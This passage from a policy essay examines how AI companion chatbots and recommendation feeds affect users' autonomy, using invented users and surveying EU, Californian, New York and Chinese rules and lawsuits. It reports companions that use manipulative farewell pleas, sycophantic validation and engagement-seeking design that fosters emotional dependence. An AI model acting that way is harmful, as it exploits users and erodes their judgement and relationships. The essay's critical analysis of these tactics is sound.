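The dilemma between self and system concerns autonomy. An assistant that knows Ilse well can help her more with difficult choices. But people accept advice more readily from someone they feel close to, so that familiarity also makes it harder to tell which conclusions are hers. The remaining dilemma, between AI companionship and human company, concerns relatedness, the sense of belonging. A companion can relieve loneliness, but loneliness often comes before strong attachment to an AI. If that attachment crowds out other people, the person may come to rely on the AI more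 and more.

### The case for coercion

Campbell (*The Commodification of Attention*, 2025) thinks gentle measures don't go far enough. In the attention economy, people give a company their attention in return for a free service, and the company auctions that attention to advertisers. Attention is scarce, so companies compete for it throughout the day. The head of Netflix once said that the company competes with sleep. Competition also drives companies to use supernormal stimuli, which are exaggerated versions of things people evolved to notice and so are unusually hard to ignore.

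Campbell argues that people have a right to control their attention, partly because they can't consent to something without attending to it. A business that captures attention in this way therefore damages the ability to consent. Campbell concludes that governments should ban the business model, as they already ban markets in organs and votes. The platforms could survive by charging a fee. Warning labels would be inadequate for the same reason as nudging people not to sell their kidneys. Campbell also doubts that informal norms, such as students putting their phones away in class, can keep up with the industry.

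Much of this is not paternalism. If feeds violate people's rights, a law against them is no more paternalistic than a law against picking pockets. The law becomes paternalistic towards users who understand the bargain and still want it. Campbell thinks these users would lose little, but a fee matters to people who can't easily pay it. The claim about consent also looks too strong, since most people in the screen-time experiment set binding limits for themselves. Many users can therefore still step back and plan if somebody gives them the means.

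One advantage of legislation over voluntary support is that an elected parliament has a better claim than a company to decide such things. But Berlin worried most about states. The proposal would also leave a large gap, because a companion app funded by subscriptions can profit from attachment without selling anyone's attention.

### A contented adult and five limits

Ruth, another invented user, is a sixty-one-year-old widow who works as a translator. She pays her bills and sees her brother once a month. She spends most evenings talking to a companion chatbot, which she prefers to people. She knows it is software, has thought about the matter, and is happy.

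Some people have something like Ruth's attachment, though they seem to be a minority. Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026) reports that under 10 per cent of 25- to 34-year-olds feel an emotional bond with an AI system, and that no group has a higher rate. Lott and Hasselberger quote a user of an AI companion who has friends and family and says the AI "fills in some too quiet corners" of city life. One respondent in Imagining the Digital Future's *From the 2026 survey* (2026) considers AI better than a real person because its words are uplifting and motivating.

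People can be content in a relationship with a chatbot without being deluded about it. In *Digital Companionship*, Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) found that people didn't think chatbots had "real" human qualities, and struggled to reconcile these relationships with social norms. Some of their unease may therefore come from other people's disapproval. Even neutral-sounding words can convey that disapproval. The communities Lee and colleagues (2026) studied disliked the word "user" because they felt it made their relationships seem less valid.

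One substantial reason for concern is that replacing human company with an AI companion may make it harder to return to human relationships, according to a commentary in Psychiatric Times (2026) based on early evidence. If so, Ruth could be content now but find it hard to change her mind at seventy. Writers have proposed several limits on what an operator may do about this.

If Ruth sets the goals, the operator may help her with whatever she came for, such as better conversation about the novels she translates. It may ask whether she has other goals, but it may not adopt "more human friends" as a goal on her behalf. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimising language models for well-being, objects that deferring to people doesn't necessarily do them good. It cites research that links attention to oneself with depression and anxiety, and attention to others with well-being. These links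 are averages, so they are weak evidence about Ruth. The paper also acknowledges that heavy-handed guidance can provoke resistance. If Ruth resented the guidance, she could easily move to an app that never mentions her brother.

A rule of openness would let the companion suggest a reading group, provided the operator tells Ruth that it designed the companion to encourage human contact. The rule would forbid making the replies duller after nine o'clock so that she drifts away without knowing why. This limit has a drawback, because some nudges work only on people who don't notice them. The rule also protects Ruth less than it appears to, since people can know about an influence and still yield to it.

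Easy refusal means that Ruth can say "stop asking me about people" and the companion stops permanently, without acting hurt. Time limits work because they are hard to override, but they are compatible with easy refusal if Ruth decides how hard a limit will be to override when she sets it. An operator may hold her to a restriction she chose, but it may not make its own suggestions equally hard to refuse.

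An operator that supports how Ruth forms her values, without favoring particular ones, could show her how her evenings have changed, remind her of a trip she had planned, or ask how she came to prefer the chatbot. It could not rank human company above AI company. This approach is not entirely neutral, because it assumes that an examined life is better than an unexamined one. A person can reasonably be tired of examining a settled choice, so asking Ruth once a year respects her more than asking every evening. The operator should still correct factual mistakes, such as a belief that the companion suffers while she is at work, just as John Stuart Mill thought it right to stop a man from stepping onto a bridge that he didn't know was unsafe.

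The duties owed to Ruth would be stronger if she were a child. A child has few settled goals for an operator to serve, and the companion would help form the standards by which the child later judged it. Knox and colleagues report that the company Curio makes stuffed animals that use a language model to talk to children as young as three. The Autonomy Institute's *Me Myself and AI* (2025) recommends that regulators ban manipulative design features and bar minors from sexualised companions.

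If Ruth were twelve, the operator could cap her hours, refuse to play a romantic partner and involve her parents, even if she were content. At seventeen, she would have a stronger claim to privacy and a say in the rules. At sixty-one, she can expect the operator to ask its question, believe her answer and drop the subject, unless she raises it again or says something suggesting she is in danger.

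## What the law requires of companies

Even if the video company owes Marek support, a court shouldn't necessarily make the company provide it. Kant separated duties of right, which a state may enforce, from duties of virtue, which nobody can enforce. A court can make a borrower repay a loan, but not out of a sense of duty, because no one can force another person to adopt a motive or a goal. Aylsworth and Castro use this distinction in their 2024 book to ask which laws on attention-seeking technology would be legitimate.

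Some wrongs are not the state's business even though it could prevent them by force. In one example, a friend promises to help someone move furniture but never means to turn up. This is wrong, but the state shouldn't force her to help. If she steals something from the house, the state may make her give it back. Theft restricts the owner's freedom to set and pursue their own ends, and for Kant the state may restrict one person's freedom only to stop that person from restricting someone else's.

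Aylsworth and Castro argue that developers restrict users' freedom when their products weaken this general capacity, so a state may regulate such products. Users' consent doesn't by itself rule out regulation. Kant held that a worker can agree to take orders for a wage, but that no one can sell themselves into slavery, because a slave gives up the power to make later choices. By analogy, Marek can agree to spend an evening on the feed, but his agreement couldn't license lasting damage to his self-control.

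This gives a state better grounds for banning harm than for demanding support. It could order the video company to build the monthly prompt, but it could not make the company care whether Marek answers it. On Kant's view, the order would be legitimate only if it protected Marek's freedom, not if it merely improved his life. Raz, who thought governments must help to provide the conditions of autonomy, would allow more. The argument also needs evidence that a product weakens people's capacities, and that evidence is thin for most adults. Aylsworth and Castro themselves oppose letting governments moderate online content, and most of the laws they favour protect children.

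### Bans on manipulation

The European Union's AI Act explicitly bans manipulation, but with high thresholds. Since February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and this must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

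If Marek's companion says it will be lonely without him and he stays for another 40 seconds, the plea may be manipulative, but the harm is not significant. A year of such pleas might do significant harm if they made him lose sleep and friends, though a regulator would have to show that the pleas were responsible. The slow drift in his feed probably doesn't meet the first condition, purposeful manipulation. Klenk would call a ranking manipulative if it is indifferent to users' reasons, but indifference is hard to describe as purposeful.

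Consumer law has a lower threshold because it doesn't require significant harm. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading and aggressive practices that are likely to change an average consumer's transactional decisions. Under the European Commission's 2021 guidance, deciding to keep scrolling through a feed is a transactional decision. The EU's Digital Services Act also bans platform interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, in cases that consumer and data protection law don't already cover.

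California's privacy law defines a dark pattern as an interface with the substantial effect of "subverting or impairing user autonomy, decisionmaking, or choice". The usual example is a hidden cancel button. *Companion chatbots* (2026), from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes a letter in which 42 state attorneys general told AI developers that "sycophantic and delusional outputs are dark patterns". On that reading, a chatbot telling Marek he had every right to miss his sister's birthday lunch could be the same kind of fault as a hidden cancel button. That is the attorneys general's view of the law, and a court might not share it.

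### What Europe requires of feeds

The Digital Services Act also gives platforms positive duties toward their users. Article 27 requires them to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems "in plain and intelligible language", along with any options for changing those parameters. Article 38 requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one version of each recommender system that is "not based on profiling".

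Marek could therefore learn that viewing time affects his ranking, but the company wouldn't have to tell him that one clip in February led to forty more. He could also switch to the version without profiling, though few people use such controls. Even if he switched, he might still follow the eleven motorcycle restorers he found through the old feed.

Articles 34 and 35 are potentially stronger. The largest platforms must assess systemic risks, including serious harm to users' physical and mental well-being, and take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against them, which can include changing a recommender system. In 2024 TikTok made a binding commitment to the Commission to withdraw from the EU its TikTok Lite rewards programme, which gave people points for watching videos. In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications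 and personalised recommendations breached the Act. These articles resemble an imperfect duty, since a platform has some choice about how to reduce a risk and Marek can't insist on a particular feature.

A one-to-one chatbot usually falls outside these rules because it doesn't publish what its users write. The AI Act does require companies to tell chatbot users that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.

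### Companion chatbots in California and New York

California's first law on companion chatbots, SB 243, has applied since January 2026. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) defines these chatbots as AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. The law exempts bots that companies use only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, so it may still cover a general assistant that people also confide in.

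The law does little for an adult like Marek. The operator must tell him that the companion is artificial if a reasonable person would mistake it for a human. It must also have a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and the protocol must include referring people in crisis to a hotline. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also show them a notice at least every three hours that "reminds the user to take a break". Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

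New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires companies to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind all users, including adults, at least every three hours that they aren't talking to a human. Marek already knows he isn't talking to a human. *What China's Emotional AI Rules Get Right About Chatbot Design* (Sofi, 2026) argues that American laws treat the problem mainly as one of disclosure and access, although much of it lies in how companies design the interaction.

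California considered regulating the interaction itself. The California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed a version of the bill that would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop companions from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates". For users of any age, the rule could have covered the most effective tactic in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, which was hinting that the companion had something more to tell. The enacted law omits it. The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids* quotes James Steyer, head of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, who called the law "basically a Nothing Burger" and blamed industry pressure.

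In September 2026 California passed a much stricter law for children, SB 1119. Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026) reports that legislators named it Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. According to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*, the law replaces SB 243's rules for minors and takes effect on 1 January 2027, though most of its requirements start on 1 July. By default, a child's companion chatbot must not send push notifications or remember earlier conversations, with some exceptions to the memory rule from age 16. It must also limit use to one hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings.

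Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop a companion from discouraging breaks, claiming to have emotions, encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support, or using flattery out of proportion to the context. A June draft instead defined a reply as sycophantic if it validated a user's preferences mainly to increase engagement, and as excessively sycophantic if this was likely to impair the user's autonomy, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. That test could have covered neutral-sounding agreement, which influenced people as much as warm agreement did in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. A ban on excessive praise might not cover it, because a chatbot can agree with everything a child says without praising them.

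Another law that California's governor signed the same day, AB 1709, bars certain platforms from giving users under 16 an "addictive feature", such as autoplay or a feed of recommended content. Knowing violations carry a penalty of up to $50,000 per affected minor, according to Biometric Update's *California child-safety laws expand age checks to addictive feeds, AI chatbots*. CBS News' *Newsom signs new laws to protect kids from social media* reports Meta's objection that it also uses personalisation to find age-appropriate content for teenagers. Under the law, a fifteen-year-old loses the personalised feed and gets no practice at managing one.

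### China's rules on human-like AI

China regulates AI companions for adults in more detail. Its Cyberspace Administration published draft rules in December 2025 and, with four other agencies, issued the final version on 10 April 2026. The rules took effect on 15 July (Chen, 2026, *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services*). They cover services that imitate a human personality to provide continuing emotional interaction, and exclude work assistants and educational tools without this feature.

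The full text appears in Japanese translation in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), and Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) summarises it in English. Several articles bear on Marek's year:

- **Article 8** bans catering to users so excessively that it induces emotional dependence or addiction and damages their real relationships.
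- **Article 10** forbids operators to make replacing social contact, controlling users' psychology or inducing dependence a goal of the service. Operators must also be able to warn users about overdependence and guide them on emotional boundaries.
- **Article 16** lets users copy and delete their chat histories.
- **Article 18** requires a reminder about time after every two hours of continuous use. Users who show signs of dependence must also get a prominent reminder that an AI is writing the replies.
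- **Article 19** requires the service to stop promptly when a user asks to leave, and forbids it to obstruct them by continuing the conversation.

Article 19 would forbid many of the farewell tactics in De Freitas and colleagues' audit, even without proof of manipulation or harm. Latham & Watkins list the two-hour reminder among the measures for users who show signs of dependence, but the full text applies it to all users in a separate sentence.

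Other articles are easier to evade. An operator that trains its companion to maximise the time users spend with it can say that dependence was never its goal. Article 8 covers effects, but it seems to require both dependence and damage to relationships. Marek might be able to show both, since he now prefers the chatbot to his sister. The fines are small, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) even when a violation endangers someone's life or health and causes harm. In serious cases, however, the authorities can order a service to close.

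A separate Chinese regulation covers feeds. Since March 2022, it has required platforms to let people switch off personalised recommendations and delete the tags that describe their interests. For Marek, deleting a "motorcycles" tag would be more precise than switching off personalisation altogether.

These protections come with political control. The rules on companions also ban content that contradicts "socialist core values", and operators must collect users' ages and details of a guardian or emergency contact. Berlin's warning about rulers who claim to know people's real selves applies especially to a state that regulates both the opinions a companion can express and its effect on users' relationships.

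### Character.AI and the proposed duty of care

No U.S. federal law specifically requires companies to test chatbots for harm to children, as Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) points out. Families have relied on general law instead. Nonnecke's *Why Congress Must Codify a Chatbot Duty of Care* (2026) explains that negligence law requires reasonable care in designing a product, and that product liability law can hold manufacturers responsible for foreseeable harm from a defective or unreasonably dangerous design.

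The best-known case concerned Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who died by suicide after becoming obsessively attached to a Character.AI chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of his mother's claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for the claims about its design and declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google settled this and several other cases on undisclosed terms, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

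Character.AI had already barred minors from its platform. Sofi describes this as managing liability, because adults could still use a product that depended on long emotional conversations. The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. The following month, Americans for Responsible Innovation reported that Disney was starting the bidding at $20 million for a licence to Character.AI's technology, and expected the technology to stay in use.

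These cases show that the threat of damages can change a company's behaviour quickly, but the company may respond by excluding the users most likely to sue. A bankrupt company may also be unable to pay later claimants. The lawsuits concerned deaths and other grave harm to teenagers, and a court would be unlikely to award Marek damages for losing interest in a choir.

Settlements over feeds have been larger. In August 2026 Meta settled states' claims that it had deliberately designed features to addict children. CBS News puts the settlement at up to $18 billion, while Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* puts it at $17.1 billion.

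Supporters of a federal duty of care want companies to act before harm occurs. The Senate version of the Kids Online Safety Act would require platforms to prevent and mitigate harm to minors, and Senator Marsha Blackburn's TRUMP AMERICA AI Act would create a duty of care for chatbots. At the end of November 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation was still urging Congress to legislate. A duty of care of this kind would require companies to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm. It might require an operator to test whether its chatbot makes teenagers dependent, but it wouldn't require the operator to help someone who wants to examine a harmless habit.

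### Vagueness, free speech and privacy

Companies complain that they can't tell in advance what "reasonable" care involves. Nonnecke replies that the standard is flexible, so a court is unlikely to expect as much from a startup as from a large company. But a cautious company may respond to uncertainty by removing useful features or excluding whole groups of users. Vagueness is a particular problem for a duty to support autonomy. Most people agree that a suicidal user should see a hotline number, but they would disagree about whether a chatbot had impaired Marek's judgement of his sister. Companies also object to detailed rules. Trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce called SB 1119 overly prescriptive and opposed it unless legislators amended it, and a startup group said it would impose disproportionate costs on small companies.

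Free speech protections limit what American legislatures can require. Sofi warns that courts could strike down rules about what a chatbot says, such as how it must answer a distressed user, and cites a 2024 appeals court ruling that parts of California's Age-Appropriate Design Code probably violated the First Amendment. Requiring timed reminders or limiting data use is legally safer because those rules don't depend on what is said in the conversation. An American law requiring the reflective questions that would have helped Ilse would be vulnerable because it would dictate what the chatbot says.

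Detecting distress also reduces privacy. SB 243 requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", and the law firm ZwillGen thinks this rules out simple keyword filters. Operators would then have to analyse private conversations more closely. Suppose a service has a million conversations a day, 500 of them involving a real crisis. A detector that catches 90 per cent of the crises and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other conversations will raise 450 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. Showing a hotline number to someone who isn't in crisis does little harm, but calling their emergency contact, which the Chinese rules require when someone clearly appears to be in extreme danger, could do much more. Detecting dependence would require still more surveillance, because operators would have to track people over weeks.

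### Protection that stops at 18

Most of the strict American rules protect only minors. Respect for adults' choices justifies some of this difference. A two-hour daily limit that Ruth could not change would override a decision she has thought about. But other rules in Adam's Law don't restrict the user. The rule that a companion may not discourage a child from taking a break makes the child freer to leave, and it would do the same for Marek. Legislators could extend that rule to adults without paternalism.

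Adam's Law will still affect adults, because every operator must either determine its users' ages or give all of them the protections for children. An operator that chooses the second option can't relax a user's default settings until it actually knows that the user isn't a child. Ruth might have to give up some privacy to keep talking after two hours.

### Why harm from relationships fits EU law badly

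EU law protects many adults' rights and regulates the products they use, but Hong Wu, a legal scholar at Oxford, thinks neither approach suits companion AI. *Wu on the Duty of Care for Companion AI* (Legal Theory Blog, 2026) sets out Wu's argument about companions that provide emotional support in mental health. Wu distinguishes four legal types of these companions, only one of which counts as a medical device, and identifies three mismatches.

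A relationship can cause harm without clearly violating anyone's rights. Marek's AI companion may have respected his privacy and told him the truth, and still have contributed to his drifting away from his sister. He would struggle to name a right that it violated.

The next mismatch Wu identifies is between fixed vulnerability and vulnerability that emerges during use. The AI Act bans systems that exploit people's weaknesses due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, if the systems distort those people's behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm. Marek was an ordinary bookkeeper in January. If he is vulnerable in December, a year with the companion made him so, and the Act's list doesn't clearly include vulnerability that develops this way.

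Product law also fits poorly with a service that needs continuous oversight. An inspector could test the companion in January and find nothing wrong because the dependence had not yet developed. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and covers medically recognised psychological harm. That would help someone whose companion caused a depressive illness, but not someone who had only lost touch with his friends.

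Wu proposes a relational duty of care that arises when a user is in serious need. Several parties would share it, but the company operating the application would bear the main responsibility. The duty would guide how courts and regulators interpret fundamental rights and the open-ended safety standards in product law. Wu doesn't want it to replace existing EU law or to impose a doctor's duties on the company.

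Wu's duty is closer to the arguments from dependence and care than anything in current EU law, and it would adjust as a user's condition changed. But the threshold for triggering it is high. Someone who tells an AI companion every night that they can't cope probably qualifies, whereas Marek, who works, sleeps most nights and reports being content, probably doesn't. The duty would fill a gap in protection against harm, but it wouldn't entitle every user to help examining their preferences.

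### The cost of acting alone

Operators can also argue that competition prevents them from supporting users voluntarily. Suppose two companies sell companion chatbots. Each can design its product to flatter users or to support them, and the table shows one company's annual profit in millions of dollars.

| The company's choice | Rival flatters | Rival supports |
|---|---|---|
| Flatter | 50 | 63 |
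| Support | 35 | 48 |

The company earns 15 million more by flattering users than by supporting them, whatever its rival does. If both companies have to support users, each earns only 2 million less than if both flatter. A law that binds both therefore cuts the cost of supporting users from 15 million to 2 million. These numbers are invented, but the mechanism is plausible, because people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were more likely to say they would return to a flattering model. Americans for Responsible Innovation also warns that teenagers may move to chatbots with fewer safeguards.

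Nonnecke thinks companies could compete on safety instead, as car makers did when the American government began publishing star ratings for crash tests. That depends on buyers wanting the safer product and being able to recognise it. Parents choosing a chatbot for a child might do both. Marek would be choosing for himself, and on a bad night the flattering chatbot would look better to him.

A law reduces the problem only if it also applies to a company's competitors. Lawyers at Latham & Watkins think China's rules on AI companions probably don't apply to providers abroad. Rules can also favour companies that can afford to comply. OpenAI's public support for SB 1119 is consistent both with sincerely wanting common standards and with wanting rules that smaller competitors would find harder to meet.

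Competition doesn't excuse deception or manipulation, just as a rival's false advertising doesn't entitle a shop to lie. It can reduce how much costly help a company owes, because a bankrupt company can't help anyone.

### How much support the law demands

The table compares what Marek might want with the rules that come closest to requiring it for adults.

| What Marek might want | Closest rule | What it leaves out |
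|---|---|---|
| A record of how his feed has changed | EU duty to explain a recommender system's main parameters | Anything about his own year |
| A feed that doesn't follow his past viewing | EU option without profiling; Chinese off switch and removable tags | Help for people who never open the settings |
| A companion that lets him leave | Chinese ban on obstructing exit | Any help in deciding whether to leave |
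| A prompt to think about his habits | Chinese two-hour reminder | Any question about what he wants |
| A chatbot that helps him reach his own view | Chinese duty to guide users on emotional boundaries | Reflective help with choices such as Ilse's |

Most of these laws try to prevent harm. The EU's transparency rules and China's controls over recommendations go somewhat further, because they give people ways to act on their own preferences even when nobody has harmed them. The Chinese duty to guide users on emotional boundaries could go further still, but it sets no standard for adequate guidance, and a regulator could use it to promote the state's view of a healthy relationship. For children, Adam's Law gives much of the control to parents, which may protect a child's future autonomy without giving the child much say now.

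None of these laws requires an operator to help an adult examine how their wants have changed. The easiest help to require would be the record of Marek's feed, because only the operator can produce it, it doesn't rank singing above motorcycles, and he can decline to read it.
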